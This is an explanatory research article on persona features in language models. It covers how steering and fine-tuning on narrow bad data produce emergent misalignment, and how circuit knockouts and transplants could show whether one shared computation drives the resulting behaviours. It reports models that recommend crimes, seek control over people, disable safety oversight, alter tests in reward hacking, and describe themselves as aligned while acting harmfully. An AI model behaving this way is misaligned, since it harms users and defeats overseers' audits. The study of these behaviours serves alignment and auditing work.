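# What a persona feature activates downstream: one shared computation or many circuits

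## What is a persona feature, and what lies downstream of it?

A persona feature is a pattern in a language model's internal activity that corresponds to a kind of character, such as a malicious, servile, childlike or sarcastic one. If researchers strengthen the pattern while the model is producing text, the text takes on that character. Usually several things change together. Strengthening a malicious feature, for example, may make a model answer in a colder tone, recommend harmful actions and state hostile aims when asked about its goals. Researchers can now find such features and strengthen or weaken them with some reliability, but they know far less about the steps that lead from the feature to the text.

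### How a transformer passes information along

A language model predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word, from the text so far. The usual architecture is the transformer, a stack of layers through which every token passes as a vector (a long list of numbers). Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, gave the description that interpretability researchers still use. Each token position has a running vector, the residual stream. Every layer reads from it, computes something, and adds the result back. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) writes one such step as

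$$r_{\ell+1}(t) = r_\ell(t) + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(r_\ell)_t + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(r_\ell(t))$$

where $r_\ell(t)$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$ and position $t$. The formula is schematic. It omits normalisation, for instance, and in many real models the MLP also receives what the attention part of the same layer has just added.

Elhage and colleagues call the residual stream a communication channel because it does no processing of its own. Whatever one layer adds stays available to all later layers unless some layer cancels it. Layers read from and write to the stream through matrices, so multiplying the output matrix of an early component by the input matrix of a later one shows how much the later component reads of what the earlier one wrote, even when many layers lie between them. Elhage and colleagues call this product "virtual weights".

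The attention part of a layer consists of several attention heads, which move information from one position to another. Each head does two separable things. Its QK part (for "query" and "key") settles where the head looks, by scoring the current position against itself and every earlier one:

$$A = \mathrm{softmax}(x^T W_Q^T W_K x)$$

Its OV part ("output" and "value") determines what the head copies by multiplying the vector at the chosen position by $W_O W_V$ and adding the result to the stream at the current position. Sawant and Krejčí (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, illustrate the two parts with a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later reaches the word "Aunt" again. The QK part finds the earlier passage, and the OV part copies "Sally" forward as the likely next word. A persona feature could affect either part, changing which words in the user's question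 a head attends to or what it copies from the same words.

The rest of the layer is the MLP (multi-layer perceptron), a block of simple nonlinear units called neurons. Attention heads draw on all positions up to the current one, but the MLP works only on the current position (*Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control*, 2025). An MLP can combine information already in the stream, so it is a natural place for a computation like "malicious speaker, and the topic is money". It is also the part that researchers understand least. Elhage and colleagues developed their framework on toy models with at most two layers and no MLPs, and they called this omission a major weakness.

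After the last layer, the unembedding matrix converts the final vector into logits, one score for each token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. Because the unembedding reads from the same stream as every other component, a vector added at an early layer can reach the logits directly, without any component in between changing it.

### Directions, features and steering

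Researchers look for concepts as directions in the residual stream, which are fixed vectors whose strength in the stream rises and falls with the concept. Single neurons are a poor guide to concepts because networks represent more concepts than they have neurons and spread each concept over many of them, which is called superposition. As Sawant and Krejčí explain, one neuron may therefore respond to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that researchers train to partly undo superposition. It rewrites each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. These directions are called features, and people can often name what they represent, such as sarcasm or insults.

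A second method needs no dictionary. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, adapted it from earlier work on chat models. Their example is a user who has found a neighbour's lost wallet, full of cash, and asks what to do. The "evil" reply is to keep the money and hand back the empty wallet. To find the direction behind such replies, they prompt the model into the character and, separately, into its opposite. A judge model scores every reply from 0 to 100 for the trait and for coherence, and they discard replies that fail on either. They then average the residual stream at one layer over the tokens of the remaining replies and subtract one average from the other. The difference is the persona vector $v$. Steering means adding it back while the model runs:

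$$h_l \leftarrow h_l + c \cdot \mu_l \cdot \frac{v}{\lVert v \rVert}$$

Here $h_l$ is the residual stream at layer $l$ and $\mu_l$ is its usual length, so the coefficient $c$ is the size of the change made by steering, as a fraction of that length. Moskvoretskii and colleagues steered a 7-billion-parameter model at layer 16 or 20.

Suppose someone adds a malicious-character vector at layer 16 and asks about the wallet. Every head and MLP from layer 17 onwards receives an altered residual stream, though many will be insensitive to the change. One head might attend more to the word "cash". An MLP might combine the malicious vector with the topic of lost property and write something that favours theft. The vector might also raise the scores of contemptuous words directly through the unembedding. The architecture allows all of these effects, and a circuit is the subset of components and connections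 that actually produces a given behaviour.

The strength of a persona feature normally depends on the layers before layer 16, the user's words and the training that shaped the weights. These are upstream of the feature. The components that read the feature and act on it are downstream. Steering sets the feature's strength by hand, bypassing the upstream part. Fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of examples, changes the weights and may alter both sides. Much recent research concerns the upstream side. For example, *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) examines which training texts strengthen persona features in four open models, given that fine-tuning on narrowly harmful data can produce broad misbehaviour ("emergent misalignment").

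A direction may also correlate with a character without causing it. In its review of earlier work, *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) notes that projecting a model's activity onto a persona vector shows only an association, and that evidence of cause requires an intervention such as steering or ablation (deleting the direction).

### The persona selection model

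*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), a paper from Anthropic, gives the best-developed account of why a model would contain whole characters. On this account, a model learns them in pre-training, when it is trained to predict the next token across a huge body of text. Novels, speeches and forum threads are hard to predict without some model of the speaker, including their beliefs, aims and manner, so the model learns a large repertoire of characters, or personas. Post-training, in which developers train the model on dialogues between a user and an "Assistant", then selects one of these characters and refines it.

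In its formal version, *the persona selection model* has four parts. Pre-training yields a distribution over personas, and with it a set of hypotheses about what the Assistant is like. Post-training updates that distribution: a training example with input $x$ and output $y$ gives more weight to characters who would answer $x$ with $y$ and less to those who would not. The outcome is still a distribution, which the conversation at hand can shift further. And the Assistant's traits are a key determinant of how the system behaves, so the way to predict its behaviour is to ask what the Assistant would do. On the strictest reading the update resembles Bayes' rule,

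$$P(\text{persona} \mid x, y) \propto P(y \mid x, \text{persona}) \, P(\text{persona})$$

though Marks and colleagues think that reading somewhat too strong for the evidence.

Some evidence that models take on characters comes from narrow training. When developers trained a model to use archaic names for birds, it could answer other questions as if it were the nineteenth century, for example by giving the number of US states as 38. A model trained to write insecure code may go on to express a wish to harm people, but this broad effect disappears if the training prompts explicitly request insecure code. Both results make sense if training gives evidence about a character, since a programmer who writes insecure code on request need not be malicious. Other evidence comes from behaviour that nobody is likely to have trained for. When asked why humans crave sugar, Claude Sonnet 4.5 referred to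 "our ancestors". When researchers began Claude Opus 4's reasoning with a phrase about hiding a secret goal, the model said the goal was making paperclips, a common aim of rogue AIs in writing about them.

The interpretability evidence is the most relevant to persona features. SAEs trained on a pre-trained model mostly still work on its post-trained version, so many of the model's features carry over. A feature for inner conflict is active both when Claude 3 Sonnet faces an ethical dilemma and when it processes a story about a character who faces one. An "Assistant Axis", a direction that separates the Assistant from other characters, exists in models before post-training as well as after. Marks and colleagues warn that features that carry over from pre-training may be easier to interpret than new ones, in which case current methods would overstate how much carries over.

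Later results partly support the account. In OLMo-3-7B, an open model whose pre-training checkpoints are public, Moskvoretskii and colleagues could extract persona vectors after 0.22% of pre-training, and vectors from early checkpoints still steered the finished chat model. The earliest had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with the final pre-training version (1 would mean the same direction). Either whatever responds to these directions downstream survived post-training, or post-training attached new machinery to directions already in place. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) suggests that post-training attaches new machinery at least some of the time. At the end of pre-training, models that had seen material about a desired persona from the first token scored 52.1% on a test of the intended values, against 49.3% for ordinary models, a gap that chance could explain. Most of the difference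 appeared only after post-training. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026), however, reports that harmful fine-tuning can also erode a model's ability to tell characters apart. In Qwen3-235B, variation across personas was concentrated along fewer dimensions afterwards, which looks more like damage than a switch to a different character.

Marks and colleagues do not claim that the Assistant is a single coherent character in all contexts, that a model always stays in character, or that the persona explains everything the system does. They describe a range of views about what else might be involved. At one end, the underlying network has goals of its own and merely plays the Assistant. At the other, it is a neutral engine that runs a simulation, and any goals belong to the simulated character. In between, some simple mechanism picks personas to serve an end that no single persona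 has. One of their own experiments is evidence against the purest form of the neutral-engine view. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 continue the words of a user who tosses a coin to choose between a task the model prefers and one it disprefers. It wrote the outcome that led to the preferred task 88% of the time and the other outcome 1% of the time. The pre-trained model showed no such bias, so post-training had affected text outside the Assistant's own lines. Anthropic's *The persona selection model*, a short summary for general readers, adds that models may become less persona-like as post-training grows longer and more intensive.

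### One process or several

The persona selection model describes which character a network enacts, but doesn't specify how the network turns that character into behaviour. Marks and colleagues explain the spread from insecure code to hostile aims by saying that "a person who does one is more likely to do the other". This explanation requires only a correlation in the training text, which a network could reproduce in more than one way. They sketch a mechanism for the neutral-engine view, in which "persona submodules" contain the logic for simulating characters, but they offer it as a mental picture, not as something anyone has located.

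If turning up the malicious feature changes tone, advice and stated goals together, the three changes may depend on a shared computation. Later layers would turn the feature into some intermediate result, perhaps a representation of a speaker who means harm, and all three behaviours would depend on it. The feature might instead be a common trigger for separate circuits that share nothing else, one that coarsens the tone, one that selects the harmful option and one that alters what the model states about itself. It might also act mainly on the output directly, raising the scores of hostile words with little computation in between. Mixtures are possible, and the answer depends on where in the model one looks. All the behaviours share the feature at one end and the unembedding at the other, so the dispute is about the computation between them.

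Two things can make it hard to tell whether a persona feature drives one process or several. First, the text a model writes becomes part of its input. Marks and colleagues note that once a reply opens by complying with a harmful request, the model tends to go on complying. Similarly, a steered model could write one cold sentence and then give bad advice because of that sentence, even if the feature had no direct effect on advice. Second, what looks like one feature may combine several. Marks and colleagues cite earlier work in which the "evil" persona vector broke down into SAE features for psychological manipulation, insults and conspiracy theories. If several circuits lie downstream of such a vector, they may start from different parts of it.

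Some indirect evidence suggests that the behaviours can separate. Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 32B on six kinds of narrowly harmful data, then asked each model whether a description of an aligned or a misaligned AI fitted it better. The models trained on risky financial, bad medical or extreme-sports advice chose the misaligned description in 96 to 100% of trials. Those trained on insecure code, security advice or legal advice always chose the aligned one, although they gave a harmful answer at least once in ten attempts on 65%, 97% and 92% of test questions respectively. A preliminary analysis found nearly perpendicular directions for harmful behaviour and self-assessment inside every model. These results are hard to reconcile with a single process producing both conduct and self-description.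 But the models differed in their training, and nobody amplified a single feature and measured both behaviours, so the split could arise upstream, with different data strengthening different features.

The answer matters for auditing. Weckauff and colleagues' insecure-code model would have passed an audit that relied on its description of itself. Marks and colleagues are hopeful about audits of a model's internals, partly because they expect the important traits to be familiar human ones that are active while the model runs, so auditors can build detectors for a list of them. If one shared computation produces all the behaviours linked to a trait, testing one of them is informative about the rest, and an auditor can monitor that computation. If separate circuits produce them, each behaviour needs its own test.

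Whether a persona feature activates one shared computation or many circuits also matters when removing a trait. Subtracting the feature should weaken every behaviour that depends on it in either case, but developers more often train against the behaviour they have noticed. If the behaviours share a computation, training a model not to give malicious advice could also weaken its hostile goals. If they use separate circuits, the advice could improve while the circuit behind the goals stays intact, and some other input might still activate it.

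## How do we know that one feature controls many behaviours?

The best evidence comes from emergent misalignment, the broad misbehaviour that can follow fine-tuning on a narrow set of harmful examples. Betley and colleagues discovered the effect in 2025 when they fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI chat model, on 6,000 programming requests paired with insecure code. The model then praised dictators and recommended crimes in conversations unrelated to programming. How often this happens depends heavily on the questions. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* gives the original rates as 20% of answers on eight selected questions and 6% on a longer set of 48. Rates from different studies are therefore hard to compare, and it is usually more informative to compare a model with its own control.

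### The toxic persona feature in GPT-4o

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI traced the effect to a small set of features. They first showed that insecure code is only one way to produce it. They had GPT-4o write 6,000 user questions in each of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, and give each question a correct answer, an obviously wrong one and a subtly wrong one. Fine-tuning GPT-4o on the wrong answers from any one field made it broadly misaligned, and fine-tuning on the correct answers did not. OpenAI's plain-language account of the work, *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025), gives the example of a model fine-tuned only on bad car maintenance advice. When a user needed money quickly, it suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

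To measure the effect, Wang and colleagues asked each model 44 open-ended questions and had another model grade the answers from 1 to 5 for evil. They counted grades of 4 and 5 as misaligned. They intended the grading to identify malicious intent and the promotion of illegal or unethical acts, so an answer that was merely wrong did not count.

They then searched for the cause with a sparse autoencoder of 2.1 million features. They trained it on the middle layer of the GPT-4o base model, before post-training, because they expected the relevant concepts to form in pre-training. For each feature, they measured how much its average strength on the 44 questions changed after fine-tuning, and averaged that change over nine misaligned models. They numbered the features by the size of the increase, so feature #10 has the tenth-largest, and kept the top 1,000 as candidates.

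To find which features cause misalignment, Wang and colleagues added each of the 1,000 candidate features to the original GPT-4o at every token, at 0.4 times the usual length of the activation vector. They took the 40 features that produced the most misalignment and tried each at strengths from 0.05 to 0.75, keeping the highest strength at which no more than 10% of answers were incoherent. Adding the ten strongest features made the original model misaligned, and subtracting them made the fine-tuned models less misaligned.

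The most powerful of the ten was #10, which Wang and colleagues call the "toxic persona" feature. It is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters in pre-training text, and on offensive passages and jailbreaks (prompts designed to make a model break its rules) in chat logs. Many jailbreaks assign the model an unscrupulous character, while others use a pretext such as historical research. The feature's peak strength separated character-based jailbreaks from harmless prompts with an AUROC of 0.96 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect), and from other jailbreaks with an AUROC of 0.93. This is good evidence that the feature represents a kind of speaker and not just a harmful topic. With the feature turned up, GPT-4o wrote like a comic-book villain, and when offered one wish, it asked for control over the lives of all people.

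Subtracting #10 worked less consistently. OpenAI reports that it almost completely suppressed misalignment in the model trained on insecure code but not in the one trained on bad legal information, so the second model's misalignment must have had other sources too. OpenAI also notes that steering hard enough to cause misalignment sometimes produces answers that are incoherent or cut off.

A further experiment suggests why fine-tuning would strengthen this feature. Wang and colleagues added #10 to the original model and measured how well the model predicted each training set. It got better at predicting every set of incorrect advice and worse at predicting almost every set of correct advice. Fine-tuning on bad advice can therefore improve the model's predictions by strengthening the feature, which also brings out the rest of the character. The feature was already clearly stronger when only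 5% of the training answers were bad, although the misalignment score was still zero.

### What the feature changes and what it leaves alone

A single misalignment score can't show which behaviours changed, so Wang and colleagues tested the steered models on a broader set of prompts, divided by type of misbehaviour. Steering with feature #10 increased recommendations of illegal acts but did not increase factual errors. Feature #31, for sarcasm and satire, could produce factual errors, and #55, which is active on sarcasm in fiction, had the most influence on absurd or satirical answers. None of the fine-tuned models had the same profile of misbehaviour as any one feature. Models fine-tuned on insecure code were more likely to mention a desire for control, and those fine-tuned on bad advice were more likely to give harmful advice.

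Other steering experiments followed from work on reward hacking, in which a model learns to cheat on programming tasks, for instance by altering the tests that check its code. Steering the original GPT-4o with #10 made it more likely to disable safety oversight and to make up answers about events after its training data ended. It didn't make the model more likely to bluff on questions that required tools it lacked. Bluffing on those questions increased when the model was steered with a different feature, which is most active on conversations in which one character deceives another.

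So #10 affects many behaviours but not all of them. This counts against the view that one process produces all misbehaviour, but the results fit either a shared computation that bluffing doesn't use or a set of separate circuits. Wang and colleagues call their evidence that distinct features mediate distinct behaviours "suggestive", and say that circuit-level work may be needed.

Part of the effect also seems to be a direct push on the output. The tokens whose output vectors line up best with #10 include "killing", "attackers" and "executions", so adding the feature raises their scores directly. OpenAI found a similar pattern in a related study that selected features by attribution, an estimate of how much each contributes to the output. Many of the top features lined up with words such as "murdering", "fraudulent" and "immoral". But the steered model also produced a coherent plan for a religion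 based on obedience. A bias towards violent words would hardly be enough to produce that, so the computation between the feature and the output must also contribute.

### The assistant persona feature

Later work examined the 1,000 features whose activation fell most during bad-advice fine-tuning. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* reports that strengthening some of them could restore a misaligned model's good behaviour. The best was #-1, the feature that fell most. Steering with it brought both misalignment and incoherence below 1% in all the misaligned models, whereas every other feature that could realign the models made them less coherent.

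The feature OpenAI calls "assistant persona" is most active on web pages that explain or instruct, and in chats it peaks on the marker that opens the assistant's turn. Strengthening it made answers clear, neutral and practical, and weakening it made them whimsical and abstract.

Adding the toxic persona feature causes misalignment and subtracting it reduces misalignment, but many of the features that realign a model when added have little power to misalign it when subtracted. OpenAI therefore describes the misaligned persona features as drivers and the assistant features as protective. A misaligned model's behaviour thus depends on at least two features with opposite effects. They may push the same later computation in opposite directions, or the assistant feature may support a different way of answering that replaces the misaligned one. We can't tell which is true by steering either feature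 and grading the answers.

### Four open models

Outsiders cannot repeat the experiment on GPT-4o because its weights are not public. Vetter and colleagues applied the method to four models with public weights: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B. They fine-tuned each on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice, which gave misalignment rates of 17 to 35% on eight open-ended questions. They used a copy fine-tuned on good advice from the same field as the baseline, rather than the original model, to cancel out changes that come simply from training on, say, medical text.

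Between 7% and 27% of features shifted under fine-tuning, and a small fraction accounted for most of the total change. Most of the 200 features with the largest shifts were unrelated to alignment, and many tracked conversation structure or particular tokens. Vetter and colleagues therefore read descriptions of the top features and chose 25 to 39 per model whose descriptions mentioned topics such as jailbreaks, manipulation or sarcasm. About 20% of these, 25 features across the four models, produced misalignment when added to a well-behaved model.

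The strongest feature, in Gemma 3, is active on attempts to put the assistant into an "uncensored" or "evil" mode. Steering with it made 62% of answers misaligned, compared with at most 35% after harmful fine-tuning. The strongest feature in Qwen reached only 16%. As a control, Vetter and colleagues steered with 50 random features per model from the same top-200 pools. In the three models for which they give averages, the highest misalignment rate for a random feature averaged 0.2% or less, compared with 2 to 5% for the selected features. They searched over several steering strengths for both groups, so the search can't explain the difference.

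Subtracting features from misaligned models also reduced misalignment, but the features that were best at causing it were not always the best to subtract. The strong Gemma 3 feature cut the rate from 35% to 5% in the model that had learned bad medical advice, but only from 25% to 16% in the model that had learned bad legal advice. The top features in Qwen and Gemma 2 failed to realign models across the three fields. Another Gemma 2 feature, which makes the model declare grandiose ambitions, brought the rate close to 1% in all three. Vetter and colleagues suggest that subtraction works best when the feature causes misalignment by the same mechanism that is active in the fine-tuned model. If so, misalignment has more than one mechanism, at least upstream, and a feature that can cause a behaviour may not be what causes it in a given model.

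Vetter and colleagues' steering results also vary in kind. Three Gemma 2 features, each added to the same model and tested on the same prompt, produced dreams of being worshipped, strict rules about the sexes and calls for mass mobilisation. Most of the effective features relate to power and control, but they do not report whether that theme reflects a common computation in later layers.

### Removing the persona before misalignment appears

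The studies so far chose their features by looking at models that were already misaligned, so the features could be by-products of the fine-tuning that can steer behaviour, rather than something the fine-tuning built on. Mohammed Suhail B Nadaf addressed this objection in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* by fixing the target in advance, using Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct with no harmful fine-tuning. Nadaf generated replies under a neutral prompt and ran the model over each reply twice, once after a prompt that described the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after one that described the same speaker as careful. Because the words of the reply were identical, any difference in the residual stream reflected how the model represented the speaker.

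From these differences Nadaf extracted four directions for each of four fields of advice. Four directions together span a subspace, the set of all their combinations. The subspaces for the four fields overlapped 657 times as much as random ones would, and most of what they had in common lay outside a comparable subspace for writing style. Removing a subspace from the residual stream means subtracting the part of the vector that lies in it:

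$$h \leftarrow h - U U^{\top} h$$

where $h$ is the residual stream and the columns of $U$ are perpendicular unit vectors that span the subspace.

Nadaf removed the persona subspace at every step of fine-tuning on harmful advice. None of the model's 2,100 answers were misaligned, compared with 27.7% without the intervention and 27.5% when a random subspace of the same size was removed. The rate was also zero when Nadaf removed only the part of the persona subspace that didn't overlap with a direction for the assistant character, which suggests that the removal didn't work by disturbing the assistant in general. Other researchers have tried softer penalties on trait directions during training, but the model tended to learn a way around them.

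The converse experiment injected the persona into the original model without fine-tuning it. As the injection strength increased, the share of misaligned answers rose from 0.0% to 0.3%, 5.6%, 19.8% and 45.4%, while at least 98% of answers stayed coherent. A random vector of equal length produced no misalignment at any strength. At the highest strength, the injected model was more misaligned than the fine-tuned one. Together, the two experiments are strong evidence that this subspace is a cause of broad misalignment in this model and that it existed before the harmful training.

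The effect depends heavily on when the subspace is removed. When Nadaf removed it only while an already misaligned model was generating answers, misalignment fell by just 36% (95% confidence interval 17 to 52%). So the subspace is necessary for the disposition to form but accounts for only about a third of it afterwards. The experiment doesn't show whether the rest reaches the output by other routes or whether removal at this late stage is a weaker intervention.

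Two attempts to prevent misalignment by acting on the weights failed. Fine-tuning follows a gradient, which specifies how each weight should change. In one attempt, Nadaf removed the persona directions from that gradient, so that the weights that write to the residual stream could not move along them. Misalignment still emerged at 26.6%, compared with 26.7% without the intervention. Evidently, other weight changes can strengthen the persona without writing its directions directly. However, this experiment trained fewer parts of the model than the activation experiment, so the two are only loosely comparable.

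Editing the finished weights did no better. After Nadaf projected the persona directions out of them, the same small injected dose as before brought the misaligned tendency back. When Nadaf extracted the persona again from the edited model, about 97% of it lay inside the subspace that the edit was supposed to have cleared. These results are based on the probability the model assigned to misaligned answers, not on graded text, and all three edits used the same set of directions in the weights. They still show that an edit can appear to remove a persona without doing so.

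The intervention during training prevented broad misalignment, but the model also failed to learn the narrow bad advice it was supposed to learn. Its score for giving that advice fell from 0.902 to 0.000, though this score comes from the same alignment grades as the main result, so it isn't an independent measurement. The intervention may have removed the model's ability to portray a bad character of any kind, in which case we can learn less about misalignment in particular from the result. Nadaf acknowledges this and did not run the tests that would show whether this happened. All of the results also come from a single 14-billion-parameter model.

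### Why the route stays unknown

All of these experiments set the strength of a feature or subspace at one point in the network and grade the resulting text. The random controls make general disruption an unlikely explanation, so the causal claim is secure for the models tested. But in GPT-4o and Gemma 3, about half of the layers come after the steered layer, and none of the experiments recorded or altered how those layers processed the persona.

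Nadaf's zero rate has several possible explanations. Before the intervention, the model gave no bad answers on some questions and bad answers nearly half the time on others. Afterwards it gave none in any of the 83 groups of questions. Nadaf observes that removing a route shared by all the behaviours would have this effect, but so would a uniform improvement in alignment. Separate circuits would also fit, because the intervention took place during training. If fine-tuning can't use the persona, none of the circuits that depend on it will start.

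A small numerical example shows why more steering wouldn't help. Let $z$ be the strength of the feature, $A$ the tendency to give illegal advice and $G$ the tendency to state hostile goals. In the first network, $A$ and $G$ both depend on one intermediate result $m$. In the second, each depends on its own intermediate result. In the third, the feature acts on the output directly.

$$
\begin{aligned}
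\text{Shared computation:}\quad & m = 2z, & A &= 3m, & G &= 5m \\
\text{Separate circuits:}\quad & m_1 = 2z,\; m_2 = z, & A &= 3m_1, & G &= 10m_2 \\
\text{Direct push:}\quad & & A &= 6z, & G &= 10z
\end{aligned}
$$

In all three networks $A = 6z$ and $G = 10z$, so adding one unit of the feature raises illegal advice by 6 and hostile goals by 10, and removing the feature reduces both to zero. The networks would give identical results however many strengths or behaviours a researcher tested. They differ only in the values of $m$, $m_1$ and $m_2$, which steering changes but does not measure.

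## What would tell one shared computation from many circuits?

Researchers cannot tell the three networks above apart by steering, so they have to study the components between the feature and the text. In a knockout, they disable one of these components and see which behaviours weaken. In a transplant, they move an internal value or a whole circuit from one behaviour to another and see whether it still works. They can also find a circuit for each behaviour separately and count the parts the circuits share.

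### The hypotheses and their mixtures

A real network may combine a shared computation, a common trigger for separate circuits and a direct push on the output. In a branching network, some components first turn the feature into an intermediate result, which separate circuits then apply to tone, advice and stated goals. In a parallel network, part of the effect passes through a shared process and the rest through separate ones that bypass it. Some branching seems likely in any model, since a contemptuous greeting and a plan for tax fraud use different words and something has to select them. The dispute is then largely about how far the shared computation extends and how much of the effect passes through it.

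### Knockouts in a worked example

Suppose a persona feature adds 2.0 logits to each of three behaviours: cold tone, illegal advice and hostile goals. The measure for each behaviour is the logit of a typical word minus that of a harmless alternative, at a fixed point in a fixed text. If the text were not fixed, the model's own earlier sentences could carry the effect from one behaviour to the next. A gain of 2.0 multiplies the odds of the typical word against the alternative by about 7.4.

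A knockout here means resetting a component to the value it has without the persona feature. Setting it to zero is simpler, but *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) notes that zero may lie outside a component's normal range, which can break the model even if the component is unimportant.

Let $m$ be the shared component, where there is one. In the parallel network, $m$ contributes 1.2 of the 2.0 logits, and a separate component for each behaviour contributes the other 0.8. The table shows how much of the effect remains after each knockout.

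| Network | Component knocked out | Cold tone | Illegal advice | Hostile goals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared computation | $m$ | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Common trigger | tone component | 0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Branching | $m$ | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Branching | tone component | 0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Parallel | $m$ | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Parallel | tone component | 1.2 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Direct push | any | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

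A single knockout can mislead. In the branching network, knocking out $m$ would remove all three behaviours and suggest that they share one computation, while knocking out only the tone component would remove one behaviour and suggest that each has its own circuit. Each conclusion would be only partly right, so the test needs knockouts at several depths.

The direct push is the hardest to establish this way, because the evidence for it is that removing a component has no effect. The same result would appear if the researcher had missed the right component, or if another component had compensated for the removed one. A better test holds all later components simultaneously at the values they have without the persona feature, so that only the feature itself reaches the unembedding. If the full 2.0 remains, the push is direct. In the other four networks, this value would fall to zero.

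### Transplants

To transplant a value, a researcher turns the persona feature up, asks for advice and records the value of an intermediate component. The researcher then returns the feature to its normal strength, asks the model about its goals and writes the recorded value into the same component. If that component is $m$ in the shared or branching network, hostile goals should rise by 2.0, because the part of the network that turns $m$ into stated goals is unchanged. In the parallel network they should rise by 1.2. In the common-trigger network they should not change, because the advice component has no effect on goals. In a real model, the recorded value would also contain traces of the first prompt, such as its topic, so a failed transplant is weaker evidence than a successful one.

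Hanna and colleagues use a different transplant, which moves a whole circuit. They work with pairs of inputs that differ in one respect, such as "The keys on the cabinet" and "The key on the cabinet", where the model should continue with "are" in one case and "is" in the other. They run the model on the original input but feed every connection outside the circuit with values from the altered input. If the circuit alone carries the behaviour, the model should still prefer "are". They express the result as faithfulness:

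$$F = \frac{c - b_0}{b - b_0}$$

Here $b$ is the whole model's score on the original input, $b_0$ its score on the altered input, and $c$ the score when only the circuit receives the original values. A faithfulness of 1 means the circuit recovers the whole effect, and 0 means it recovers none. Running one task on another task's circuit tests whether the two tasks share a mechanism.

The same procedure works in the example if the altered run lacks the persona feature, so that $b = 2.0$ and $b_0 = 0$. The next table shows what happens when the model is asked about goals while only the circuit for illegal advice is active, along with the overlap between the two circuits. The overlap is the Jaccard index, which is the number of intermediate components in both circuits divided by the number in at least one.

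| Network | Goals rise when an intermediate value comes from an advice run | Faithfulness of the advice circuit on goals | Jaccard overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared computation | 2.0 | 100% | 100% |
| Common trigger | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| Branching | 2.0 | 0% | 33% |
| Parallel | 1.2 | 60% | 33% |
| Direct push | 0 | 100% | no components to compare |

In the branching network, the advice circuit consists of $m$ and the advice component. It cannot produce hostile goals because the component that turns $m$ into goals lies outside it, so its faithfulness is zero even though the whole effect passes through $m$. The parallel network has exactly the same overlap but a faithfulness of 60%. Transplanting a value therefore shows whether a later process for goals can use what an earlier process for advice has computed, while transplanting a circuit shows whether the two processes are the same from end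 to end.

### Reading an overlap figure

Overlap is easier to compute than either transplant, and researchers often report it, but the numbers need careful interpretation. The two common measures can differ considerably. As an example of a realistic circuit size, *What Drives Representation Steering?* (Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha, 2026) reports that about 900 of 8,790 edges in Gemma 2 2B recover 85% of the steering effect of a refusal vector. An edge connects the output of one component to the input of a later one.

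If two circuits of 900 edges have 810 in common, they share 90% of their edges. The Jaccard index is lower, because it divides by the edges in either circuit:

$$J = \frac{810}{900 + 900 - 810} = \frac{810}{990} \approx 82\%$$

If two sets of equal size share a fraction $s$ of their members, their Jaccard index is $J = s/(2-s)$, so $s = 2J/(1+J)$. A Jaccard index of 21% therefore means that about 35% of each circuit is shared. The two measures differ most at intermediate values, which are the most open to dispute.

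When the circuits differ in size, many researchers divide the number of shared edges by the size of the smaller circuit. A 90-edge circuit that lies entirely inside a 900-edge circuit then scores 100%, although the Jaccard index for the pair is 10%. A high score shows that the larger circuit contains most of the smaller one, but the larger circuit may still do much that the smaller one does not.

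Two circuits of $n$ and $K$ edges drawn at random from a model with $N$ edges share $nK/N$ edges on average. For the sizes above this is $900 \times 900 / 8{,}790 \approx 92$ edges, or about 10% of each circuit and a Jaccard index of 5%. Hanna and colleagues use the hypergeometric distribution to calculate how likely an overlap at least as large as the observed one would be by chance. Circuits can pass this test with little in common. The standard deviation here is about 9 edges, so an overlap of 120 edges would be well beyond chance even though it is only 13% of each circuit.

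Random draws are also too low a baseline, since some connections matter for nearly any text and will turn up in every circuit. Complete overlap is unrealistic even between circuits for the same task. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) compares circuits for variants of a single task, such as differently worded versions, and finds average Jaccard indices between 0.30 and 0.66 among the top 5% of edges, where chance would give about 0.03. So two behaviours with a Jaccard index of 0.4 could be as similar as two phrasings of one behaviour.

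### When overlap and function disagree

The example showed that pairs of circuits with the same overlap can transfer to different degrees. Hanna and colleagues found this in GPT-2 small, an OpenAI model from 2019. For each of nine simple tasks, they took the smallest circuit that reached 85% faithfulness, then measured overlap and faithfulness for every pair. Across all pairs, faithfulness and overlap in components had a correlation of 0.86. Much of that correlation comes from the extremes, because circuits with almost nothing in common do not transfer and near-identical ones do.

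When circuits overlapped moderately, the amount of overlap predicted poorly how well each would work on the other's task. The circuits for naming a capital city's country ("Tirana, the capital of") and naming a thing's category ("diamonds, and other") had a Jaccard index of 0.58. The category circuit reached a faithfulness of 0.61 on the capitals task, but the capitals circuit reached only 0.2 on the category task. The circuits for two versions of a number-comparison task had an index of 0.64, only slightly higher, but transferred well in both directions.

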